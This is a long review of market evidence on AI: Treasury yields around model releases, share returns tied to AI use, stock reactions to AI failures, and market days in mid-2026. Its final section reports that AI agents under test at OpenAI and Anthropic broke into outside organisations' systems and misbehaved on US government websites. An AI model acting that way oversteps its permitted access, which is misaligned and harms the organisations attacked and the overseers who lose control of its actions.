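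Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied US government bonds (Treasuries). A Treasury's payments are fixed, so its price, unlike a share's, mainly reflects how much investors value future money. The study covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, and ended before the US tariff announcements of 2025. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average from their level 15 trading days before a release, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days afterwards. In a September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi report that the median response was also negative, so one or two extreme releases cannot fully explain the fall.

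A bond's yield falls when its price rises, because the buyer pays more for the same fixed payments. If the yield on a bond that pays $1,000 in ten years falls from 4.00% to 3.90%, its price rises from about $676 to $682. Yields fell around these releases, so people who already owned Treasuries gained. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports that yields fell but wrongly says that bond prices also fell, which would mean that investors had become less willing to hold government debt.

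Interpretations of the result also conflict. According to *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, an article in the financial trade press, bond investors seem unconvinced that AI will transform the economy. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors take the possibility seriously, since a new chatbot would otherwise be unlikely to affect the price of government debt. Investors could expect AI to change the economy greatly but benefit most people little. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that fear of job losses and greater inequality would fit the results, but that she had no specific evidence for this.

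### Thirty releases and the Metaculus forecasts

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a larger study, with 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the results are similar with Meta and DeepSeek included. Average yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that allows one day to belong to several releases, and assumed that the effects add up.

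They then tested how often chance would produce such movements. In a permutation test, they repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year. This assumes that labs release models at random within a year. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real pattern of release dates and sliding the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs a long stretch of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

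They also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Users forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general skill with robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values, the probability of a movement at least as large as the one observed if releases had no connection with yields. Each p-value combines the results for ordinary Treasuries and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) at many maturities, and is corrected for the greater chance of a fluke when many results are tested.

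| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the shorter period and for releases that brought the forecast forward, but weaker for all releases together. Testing two periods raises the chance of a false positive, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value. That raises the permutation p-value for all releases to 0.078, above the usual 0.05 threshold. For releases that brought the forecast forward, the doubled p-value is 0.014, still well below the threshold.

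In the shorter period, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved further forward. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Over the longer period, the correlations were much smaller and not statistically significant.

Other news could still have caused the falls. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could itself have lowered yields. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the good-news releases, although the falls were not statistically significant when some dates were left out. The falls at long maturities also remained after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and after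 comparisons with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and Treasury auctions.

The timing is harder to explain, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders do see models early, and METR, which tests AI systems, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. It is less obvious how bond traders would have learned about a model two or three weeks ahead.

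Another oddity is that yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news, possibly because the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. Nearly all of these changes come from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95% after that, so they provide little evidence about later releases.

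### Lower growth, less doom or safer government debt

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, unlimited abundance affects bond prices just as extinction does, because an extra dollar would be worthless after either. A higher chance of either raises yields, as does faster expected consumption growth. Falling yields therefore suggest investors expected slower consumption growth or thought extinction or abundance had become less likely. Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but it explains little of the movement in this model.

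The implied changes in investors' beliefs are very large. The average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of doom or abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. A probability cannot fall below zero, so if beliefs changed only around releases, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%. That compounds to slightly more than even odds of doom or abundance within 25 years, which seems implausible for the average bond investor in 2022. News between releases may have raised the probability again, but the simple model could also be wrong.

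Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changing odds of doom or abundance could be the whole explanation by comparing the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS that mature on the same date. A higher chance of extinction would lower both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Around the real releases, ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of about nine years or more. Something else, perhaps expected inflation, must therefore have changed too, although the odds of doom may still have played some part.

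Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that yields may have fallen because investors expected faster growth. The US government repays its debt out of future budget surpluses. When incomes grow faster, tax revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending rises much less, since the cost of Medicare, for instance, depends mostly on how many people turn 65. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect and make government debt safer.

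Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. They report that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15-day windows around 17 model releases. On their figures, that would correspond to expected growth rising by about 0.013 percentage points per release. Falling yields can thus imply slightly faster or noticeably slower growth, depending on the economic model used.

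Their numbers need some caution. They put the fall in yields at 70 basis points in one part of the post and 101 in another, and they give two figures for how strongly tax revenue responds to growth. Under the official forecast, the government also runs deficits for the next 30 years, so the whole value of its debt depends on an assumed improvement after that. Kung and colleagues themselves warn that Congress may give away any windfall in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

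Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that investors thought default less likely, since the price of five-year insurance against a US government default did not follow the fall in five-year yields. Inflation expectations don't clearly explain the fall in yields either. Kung and colleagues say they fell, as one would expect if AI makes production cheaper. In the 2026 study, however, they fell at all maturities around disappointing releases but only at long maturities around good-news ones. The other explanations in which growth rises and yields fall, such as a shift of wealth towards people who save more, remain possible.

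These findings do not show that AI has lowered interest rates overall. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (June 2026) reported that Treasury yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because companies were selling so many bonds to pay for data centres. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes several ways in which this borrowing adds to the supply of long-term debt. Companies borrow throughout the year, so a study of release dates would miss most of the effect of this borrowing on yields.

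### Open-weight and closed models

Most of the models in these studies were closed, meaning the labs did not release the trained parameters. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the analysis to 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 of them open-weight. He confirmed that long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the median closed release, in a window of 15 trading days on either side. However, they rose by roughly 10 basis points around the median open-weight release. Across all 47 releases, the effect was about zero.

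The first study's estimates implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, at a time when those yields averaged about 4.25%. But once Björkegren includes open-weight models, he can't distinguish the cumulative effect from zero.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so the difference suggests that investors care about who will profit from it or how it will spread. Companies that run open models themselves may need to borrow to buy computers, and more borrowing raises interest rates. Or investors may think open-weight models make catastrophe more likely, since nobody can recall them. Of all the results in these studies, the rise in yields around open releases comes closest to what the investor-fear hypothesis would predict, but abundance, faster growth and heavier borrowing would raise yields too.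 In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise was also hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference in market reactions based on a model's score, its closeness to the frontier, or whether the Metaculus forecast had moved earlier or later. The Metaculus result conflicts with the main finding of the 2026 study. The two samples differ, since Björkegren's has many more open-weight models and ends four months earlier, but a pattern that depends on the sample deserves less confidence than the p-values alone would justify.

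### Shares that rise and fall with AI use

For shares, the most detailed evidence comes from Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They did not decide in advance which companies depend on AI. Using records from the OpenRouter marketplace, which they estimate handles about 2% of the world's AI use, they combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into a single index. For each company they then estimated

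R = α + β(AI) × AI + β(m) × Rm + error

R is the share's weekly return, AI is the index of growth in AI use, and Rm is the market's return. A share has a positive β(AI) if it tends to do better than expected from the market's return in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. Borri and colleagues re-estimated β(AI) every week from the previous 13 weeks and used it to sort companies into five groups of about 680.

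Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.604 percentage points more per week than those in the least exposed fifth between March 2024 and March 2026, or about 31 percentage points a year before compounding. The groups differ from the usual idea of AI shares. Among large companies, the advertising-software firm AppLovin has the highest exposure, and the travel company Expedia is also near the top. AMD, which sells AI chips, has one of the most negative exposures. The three numbers for each company are estimated from only thirteen weeks of data, so many individual rankings are probably unreliable even if the averages are sound.

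Borri and colleagues compared the two extreme groups around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and around 36 releases by other developers, including xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. The table shows how much higher the exposed companies' returns were. The figures in brackets are t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error), and a value of about 2 is usually considered statistically significant. The stricter adjustment also removes returns associated with a company's size, valuation, profitability, investment and recent performance.

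| Period and adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after, market only | 1.09% (2.21) | 0.29% (0.86) |
| Day before to day after, stricter | 0.61% (1.62) | 0.28% (1.19) |
| Release day to five trading days later, market only | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Release day to five trading days later, stricter | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

Exposed shares did better around frontier releases, but neither frontier result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance under the stricter adjustment. The difference between frontier developers (1.09%) and other developers (0.29%) is 0.80 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.59 if the two sets of releases are independent, so chance could easily have produced it.

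Borri and colleagues' three-day window for DeepSeek R1 ends on 22 January 2025, so it includes the rally after the Stargate announcement but not the sell-off five days later.

Even outside the weeks with frontier releases, exposed companies earned 0.343% more per week than the other group. Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may demand a higher return for the risk of owning these shares, or that AI's progress may have repeatedly surprised them. If the higher return is compensation for risk, the risk is that people will use AI less than expected, because these shares do badly when AI use grows slowly. This differs from the tail-risk premium that frightened investors would demand.

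### Rewards for speed and signs of fear

When a leading lab releases a model, shares of companies that benefit from AI use seem to outperform shares of those that do not. This fits the idea that investors reward progress, but the labs are mostly absent from the data. A release date also doesn't show how quickly a lab worked or which safety tests it skipped. Testing whether investors reward speed would require comparing models released early with similar models released late.

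Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the 30 releases. The Nvidia result is not very informative because the share price is so volatile. If its daily movements have a standard deviation of 3%, the average cumulative movement over 60 trading days, across 30 releases, would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, enough to hide a substantial gain or loss.

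Yields on the bonds of financially strong companies also fell around the good-news releases, so developers might benefit a little from cheaper borrowing. A company that borrowed $100 billion at a rate 10 basis points lower would save $100 million a year, which is trivial beside the cost of a large data centre. Still, such a saving would mean that advances in AI reduce AI companies' borrowing costs rather than raise them.

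None of these designs is well suited to detecting fear of catastrophe. Comparing exposed with unexposed shares cancels out any fear of extinction, which would lower both groups alike. Bond yields could reveal it in principle. If investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction rose by 0.1 percentage points, yields should rise by about 10 basis points, roughly the smallest movement these studies can detect. But that estimate would have to rise by this much at the average release, which would add up to 3 percentage points over 30 releases. Smaller increases in fear would probably go undetected, and lower growth expectations could offset the effect of even large increases on yields.

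Fear of a disaster that most people survive lowers yields, so the falls around closed releases could also reflect such fear, along with other changes of opinion. Labs tend to publish their safety findings with a new model, so even a clear reaction on a release date could be a response to the findings or to the model. A better test of fear would use dates on which investors learned of a danger and little else.

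## Studies of share prices after AI failures and safety scares

When a company's AI system fails in public, investors get news about the dangers of AI on a known date, often without a new model being released at the same time. Several researchers have collected such failures and measured how the companies' share prices moved. Most of these companies use AI or sell products that contain it, because few frontier labs are publicly traded.

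### Wrong answers, injuries and bias

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell further at small companies than at large ones. Later failures also cost shareholders more than earlier ones. Inaccurate systems brought the largest losses, followed by unsafe systems, privacy breaches and unfair treatment.

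This order does not match the seriousness of the harm, since a chatbot's wrong answer may hurt nobody while an unsafe machine can kill. But inaccuracy gives every customer a reason to doubt the product. People treated unfairly by a hiring program are usually not customers, and they may never learn why the company rejected them. The ranking fits the theory that a share price reflects only the costs that the company itself expects to pay.

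The difference between small and large companies may be mostly arithmetic. A lawsuit that costs $50 million takes 5% off the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.005% off one worth $1 trillion. The listed companies that own or back frontier labs, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, are in the larger group. The larger losses in later years are harder to interpret. Investors may have become more worried about AI failures, or companies may have come to depend on AI for more of their revenue.

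Chinchankar (2022), in *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, studied only bias, measuring the abnormal returns of ten large American technology companies on the day that news of a biased AI system came out. She found no consistent, statistically significant reaction, and concluded that there was no evidence that concern for shareholders makes companies prevent or correct such bias. But ten companies are too few to rule out a modest fall in share prices. If there was one event per company and unexplained daily movements had a standard deviation of 2%, the average would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. A typical fall of 1%, or $10 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, could easily go undetected.

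Investors seem similarly indifferent to some harms unrelated to AI. *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (2025) reports no stock-market effect when companies are accused of violating human rights. There too, the victims are mostly outsiders with little power to penalize the company.

The largest estimate comes from Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* They studied AI incidents at five American financial companies and found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one large loss can produce such an average. If four had lost 5% each and the fifth 85%, the average would also be −21%. They also report that the companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker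 cash flow than other financial companies. They interpret this as a consequence of the incidents, but companies already in trouble may also be more likely to have AI failures, and their shares may fall further on any bad news.

### The correction from cyber-incident research

Economists have studied share prices after hacking and data breaches since at least 2003, and most have concluded that such incidents lower a company's value. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, tested this again with newswire headlines about 119 companies from 2012 to 2022. Over three days around the news, the average cumulative abnormal return, which is the difference between actual and expected returns, was −0.89%. The losses totalled $277 billion of market value, with a median of $123 million per incident. By the usual test, the probability of such an average return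 arising by chance was well below 1%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after two standard corrections.

One correction accounts for shares becoming more volatile when there is news about the company. Without it, a researcher who compares a fall with the share's movements in quiet months will overestimate how unusual the fall is. If volatility doubles around an incident, the correction reduces a t-statistic of 3 to 1.5.

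The other correction allows for companies whose shares move together. If several companies with incidents belong to the same industry, bad news about that industry can lower all their shares at once, so they do not provide independent evidence. With n events whose abnormal returns have an average correlation of c, the adjustment is

adjusted t = t × √[(1 − c) / (1 + (n − 1)c)]

With 120 events and a correlation of only 0.02, a t-statistic of 3 falls to about 1.6, which is below the usual threshold. The correlation will be lower if the events are years apart, and higher if many of them happen in weeks when AI shares are all rising or falling. An average over 120 AI failures, such as Song and colleagues', is therefore convincing only if it is still statistically significant after both corrections.

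The corrected estimate is still −0.89%, but the data are equally compatible with no loss and with a loss twice as large, so the corrections do not prove that cyber incidents are harmless to shareholders. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a newer version of the study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, reports an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, after data breaches, and of 5.2%, or $1.2 billion, for health companies. It reports no clear effect of ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock a company's files until it pays. A breach exposes customers, who can sue or leave, and health companies hold particularly sensitive records.

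### Poorly rated companies after ChatGPT's release

Ceccarelli and Wang model careful and careless companies, and predict that investors will demand a tail-risk premium from the careless ones. They measured share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 rather than studying failures at particular companies. They judged how carefully a company managed social risks by its environmental, social and governance (ESG) score, a grade that rating agencies sell to investors.

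From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-scoring fifth of companies had an average CAR of −2.9%, and the best-scoring fifth had an average of +1.0%. After controlling for industry, size and profitability, which could explain part of that gap, Ceccarelli and Wang still found that the worst-scoring fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth. Differences among the better-scoring companies were small, which is consistent with investors avoiding careless companies rather than seeking out admirable ones.

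The link was much stronger among companies with high exposure to AI, which made up about 17% of the sample. These companies were above the median in their hiring of AI workers, in how much of their staff's work AI could do, and in the data they owned. Only the social part of the score was linked to returns, not the environmental or governance parts. Within the social part, privacy and data security scores had the strongest link, which agrees with the cyber research on data breaches.

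Ceccarelli and Wang then looked for the reason in earnings forecasts and option prices. Analysts did not cut their earnings forecasts for poorly rated companies any more than for others, whether for one year, five years or the long term. But options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for poorly rated companies, although one of the two measures was significant only at the 10% level. This suggests that investors feared a rare large loss more than a steady decline in profits. However, option prices did not move more at AI-exposed companies, which makes it harder to be sure that AI caused the fear.

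The timing also leaves room for other explanations. The link between ESG scores and returns was not statistically significant over the three days around ChatGPT's release. It became significant only when Ceccarelli and Wang extended the window to five trading days after the release. A slow reaction is plausible because ChatGPT's popularity took time to build. But the full window runs to 14 December 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by half a percentage point, and such news can affect well-rated and poorly rated companies differently.

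### A premium of 20% a year

If investors demand a premium for holding careless companies, those companies' shares should return more in years without a disaster. Ceccarelli and Wang tested this with a hypothetical portfolio, buying the worst-rated fifth of AI-exposed companies in January 2023 and betting against the best-rated fifth. By December 2024 it had gained about 55%, versus about 16% for the same strategy among companies with little AI exposure. After they adjusted for common influences on returns, the AI-exposed portfolio earned an extra 0.08 to 0.09% a day, and the other earned almost nothing extra.

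That is more than 20% a year, which seems far too large for the premium they have in mind. Suppose investors required a return of 8% a year from a company, then became worried and pushed its share price down 4%. With constant expected cash flows, the new required return is 8% / 0.96, or about 8.3%. The fall in December 2022 therefore implies an extra return of a fraction of a percentage point a year. Even if investors expected the danger to last only two years, a 4% discount would add about 2% a year. Most of the later gain must have another cause. Poorly rated companies may have profited more from AI than expected, or investors may have sold them too cheaply in 2022.

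Ceccarelli and Wang are cautious about the size of the gain because they had only 211 AI-exposed companies to choose from and their calculation ignores trading costs. They report t-statistics just above 2 and do not claim to have discovered a new kind of priced risk. Whatever the cause, a shareholder who sold careless companies' shares out of fear of AI and stayed out for two years missed a large return.

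### The test on Altman's dismissal

Ceccarelli and Wang repeated their test on a second date, 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. They chose it because the dismissal revealed nothing new about what AI could do but, in their view, made investors more worried about governance and safety. Of all the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of a safety scare at a frontier lab. The table compares its results with those of the ChatGPT test, in percentage points of CAR after controls, with t-statistics in brackets.

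| | ChatGPT's release | Altman's dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| ESG score one standard deviation better | +1.11 (3.6) | +0.47 (2.4) |
| Worst-rated fifth compared with middle fifth | −2.29 (−2.5) | −0.81 (−1.8) |
| Additional effect of a better score at AI-exposed companies | +1.88 (2.8) | +0.80 (2.3) |

Around Altman's dismissal, a score one standard deviation better was associated with a cumulative abnormal return about 0.3 percentage points higher at ordinary companies and 1.1 percentage points higher at AI-exposed ones. The difference between the two has a t-statistic of 2.31, so it is significant at the usual 5% level, though not by much.

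The dates in Ceccarelli and Wang's study are a problem. They describe a three-day window, but their results table covers four days, from one trading day before the dismissal to two after it. The news came on Friday, shortly before the New York market closed. If Friday is the day of the event, the window includes all of Thursday's trading and nearly all of Friday's, when investors did not yet know about the dismissal. On the other two days, Monday and Tuesday, investors were also reacting to Microsoft's job offers and the employees' revolt.

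The test also assumes that investors understood the dismissal as safety news, although the board did not give safety as a reason. Investors might equally have worried that the leading supplier of AI models was about to collapse, which would hurt companies that planned to rely on it. That worry would explain why AI-exposed companies reacted more, but not obviously why poorly rated ones did worse, unless low scores also indicate companies that cope badly with any disruption.

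A good ESG score may well indicate that a company has more competent managers, but it may just reflect a larger department for answering rating agencies' questions. Ceccarelli and Wang offer some evidence of competence, finding that companies with better scores in October 2022 were less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in the next two years. They also found no link between a company's score and how far it had adopted AI. But rating agencies disagree with one another, and when Ceccarelli and Wang used scores from a competing agency, Sustainalytics, without a statistical correction for noise, the ChatGPT result was not significant.

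The lesson from the cyber studies applies here too. All the returns in each test come from a single event, so the 1,755 companies in the Altman test are not 1,755 independent observations. If investors happened to prefer safer companies that week for an unrelated reason, hundreds of well-rated shares would have risen together. For ChatGPT's release, Ceccarelli and Wang used a method that allows for such shared movements, and the result held, with a p-value of about 0.01. For the Altman test they report ordinary t-statistics, some barely above 2, so those results deserve less confidence.

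Even if both results are right, they apply only to companies that use AI, because the sample excludes technology firms. A bank that loses 1% of its value in a safety scare has a reason to improve its own controls. It might also ask its supplier for a more reliable model, but the results are no evidence that investors wanted the supplier to slow down.

### Two falls in Alphabet's shares

In February 2023, Alphabet's subsidiary Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that contained a false claim about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% in a day. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) puts the loss at more than $100 billion and notes that it coincided with growing criticism of the company's technical readiness in AI.

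In February 2024 Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including soldiers of various races in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google suspended the feature on a Thursday, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% the following Monday.

Competition can explain why Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after the Bard error. The expected cost of the harm cannot, because the error harmed almost nobody and no court would have awarded damages for a mistake about astronomy. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and investors were already asking whether chatbots would take users away from Google's search engine, the source of most of Alphabet's profit. The faulty advertisement made it look as though Google had rushed out an inferior product. Investors sold Alphabet's shares because they thought it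 was falling behind, and a company that wants to reverse such a loss needs a better model quickly.

The Gemini case is more ambiguous. The pictures offended many people and Google had to withdraw a product, so investors may have expected political trouble or a loss of trust in its other services. But the failure also suggested that Google could not control its models as well as its competitors could. Alphabet's shares fell two trading days after the withdrawal, which weakens both explanations. If investors mainly punished harm, the Gemini pictures should have cost Alphabet more than the Bard error, but they appear to have cost it less. Two cases are not enough to show whether investors did so, since much else was different in 2024.

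A standard event study might exaggerate such losses. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain that economists often estimate a share's expected return partly from an index of its industry. When the chip maker Intel announced a delay in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. An index that includes AMD therefore makes Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal return too negative. The same error would affect Alphabet if Microsoft's shares rose because Google had stumbled. When AI news lowers the whole index, the expected return is too low and the study understates the loss.

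### Policy news and newspaper coverage of AI risk

Individual failures may matter less to investors than a general sense that AI is becoming more dangerous. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether investors demand a higher return from companies sensitive to news about AI risk. She collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk published between 2016 and 2025. A statistical model grouped the articles into topics by their wording, and she matched the topics to seven broad kinds of risk. Four kinds produced a usable daily measure of news coverage: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. The category for failures of AI systems themselves, which includes loss of control, did not produce a usable measure.

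Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to returns. Companies whose shares tended to rise when coverage of misinformation unexpectedly increased earned about 0.5% a month more than those whose shares tended to fall. Fear of misinformation would produce the opposite result, because a share that rises on bad news works like insurance, and worried investors should accept a lower return on it.

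Shen tries to explain the puzzle by looking at the days when the measure peaked. Most of the news on those days was about policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. She suggests that such news made future rules clearer, and that investors wanted compensation for holding shares that did badly when the rules were uncertain. Her interpretation is reasonable, but she arrived at it after seeing the result, and the measure may capture something else. If she is right, investors care about AI risk largely because of how governments respond to it, and clear rules help companies that invest heavily.

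### Which harms reach shareholders

Companies' filings are another source of evidence on which AI harms matter to investors, because American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared them with the filings of the companies involved. They could check 1,901 of these incidents against filings from both before and after the event.

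The filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, a group that includes false information, unreliable systems and security weaknesses. They did so for 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had warned of the first kind of harm in its filings, but not the second.

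Companies may fail to report costs, so a harm they don't disclose may still have cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, but the models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's. The gap is too large for classification errors to explain, and it appears within the same companies. At Microsoft, earlier filings had covered 60% of system failures and none of the harms to society.

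Disclosure has become more common. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a kind of risk that the company had never mentioned in its filings, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others in which share prices reacted less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Wider disclosure might therefore make future falls in share prices smaller, contrary to the trend that Song and colleagues found, because investors would already have allowed for the risk.

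The evidence is consistent with large companies typically losing around 1% of their market value after an AI failure, but also with them losing nothing. The best-supported figure is the 1.3% average loss after data breaches, but it comes from cyber incidents in general, not AI. Small companies probably lose more, and so do companies whose failure makes customers doubt the product or exposes customers' private data. Share prices seem to fall little or not at all after failures that involve unfair treatment, and there is no sign that they fall in response to damage to society at large. A loss of 1% would barely affect a large developer's ability to raise money.

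Many AI incidents involve no company with a share price to study. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. They had to leave out OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Some companies did change course after causing harm. Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press.

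## Market days in July to September 2026: accidents compared with calls to slow down

From July to September 2026, news about AI dangers and news about slowing AI development often came on different days, so investors' reactions to the two can be compared. If investors mainly fear dangerous AI, AI shares should fall after accidents, but if they mainly fear lower spending on chips, chip makers' shares should fall when labs talk of slowing down.

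The clearest fall came on Monday 14 September, when the SOX chip index lost 5.9% after the calls to slow down. A similar fall explained by an accident is hard to find, although other news obscures the market's reaction to most of the accidents.

### Seven announcements and three market reactions

| Date in 2026 | News | Kind | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in at its systems | Danger | Release of Kimi K3, company earnings, fighting between the US and Iran |
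| 20 July or soon after | OpenAI said that agents it was testing had carried out the break-in | Danger | Doubts about AI spending, Chinese competition |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | Danger | Earnings season |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training | Danger with slowdown | An earlier pause in some tests of its Astra model |
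| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone | Danger | Rising oil prices, high inflation |
| 12 September (first traded on 14 September) | Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed | Slowdown | OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026, oil prices, bond yields |
| 25 September (first traded on 28 September) | OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents misbehaved on US government websites | Danger with slowdown | Bond yields, oil prices, a large Nvidia share buyback, a report on Chinese chip purchases |

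Sorting the news by kind takes some judgement. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a slowdown but also warned that rogue agents might soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. I count the essay as slowdown news because the request was new and Anthropic had issued warnings before.

The next table compares closing prices for the three periods that have the best data. The July column comes from Taboga's study of Kimi K3 and covers two trading days. The table uses Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell protection against hackers, in place of a cybersecurity index.

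| | 16–17 July | 14 September | 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −0.5% | −0.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.1% | about −0.6% | no data |
| Nasdaq Composite (all shares on that exchange) | no data | −0.6% | −0.9% |
| SOX chip index | −5.8% | −5.9% | no data |
| Nvidia | −4.6% | −3.4% | +1.7% |
| Microsoft | no data | +2% or more | no data |
| Meta | −5.2% | +2% or more | −4.8% |
| SoftBank | no data | −10.7% | no data |
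| Palo Alto Networks | no data | +13.3% | +4.6% |
| Zscaler | no data | +16.8% | +3.3% |

The broad indices are a poor guide to how individual shares moved. The S&P 500 fell further on 28 September than on 14 September, but Nvidia did far worse on the 14th. That day, large gains in some technology shares offset large losses in others.

### The accidents of July and the August pause

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own tests, so investors had no particular lab to blame. Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, came out the same day, and the pattern of losses fits fear of competition better than fear of hacking.

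Investors were also nervous about chip shares before either announcement. On 17 July, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) described concern about chip makers' valuations and whether their revenues would last. A month later, *Investors hunt for long-term AI winners as cloud constraints ease* (Masoni, 2026) attributed July's heavy losses in chip shares to doubts about whether AI spending was worth it and to growing Chinese competition.

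OpenAI's admission had two advantages over Hugging Face's disclosure as a test of market reaction, because it named a lab and came several days after Kimi K3. It was still an imperfect test, since OpenAI had no listed shares and doubts about spending persisted. Anthropic disclosed three more break-ins during an earnings season in which AI shares rose. Results from Microsoft and Amazon had reassured investors that demand for computing was strong.

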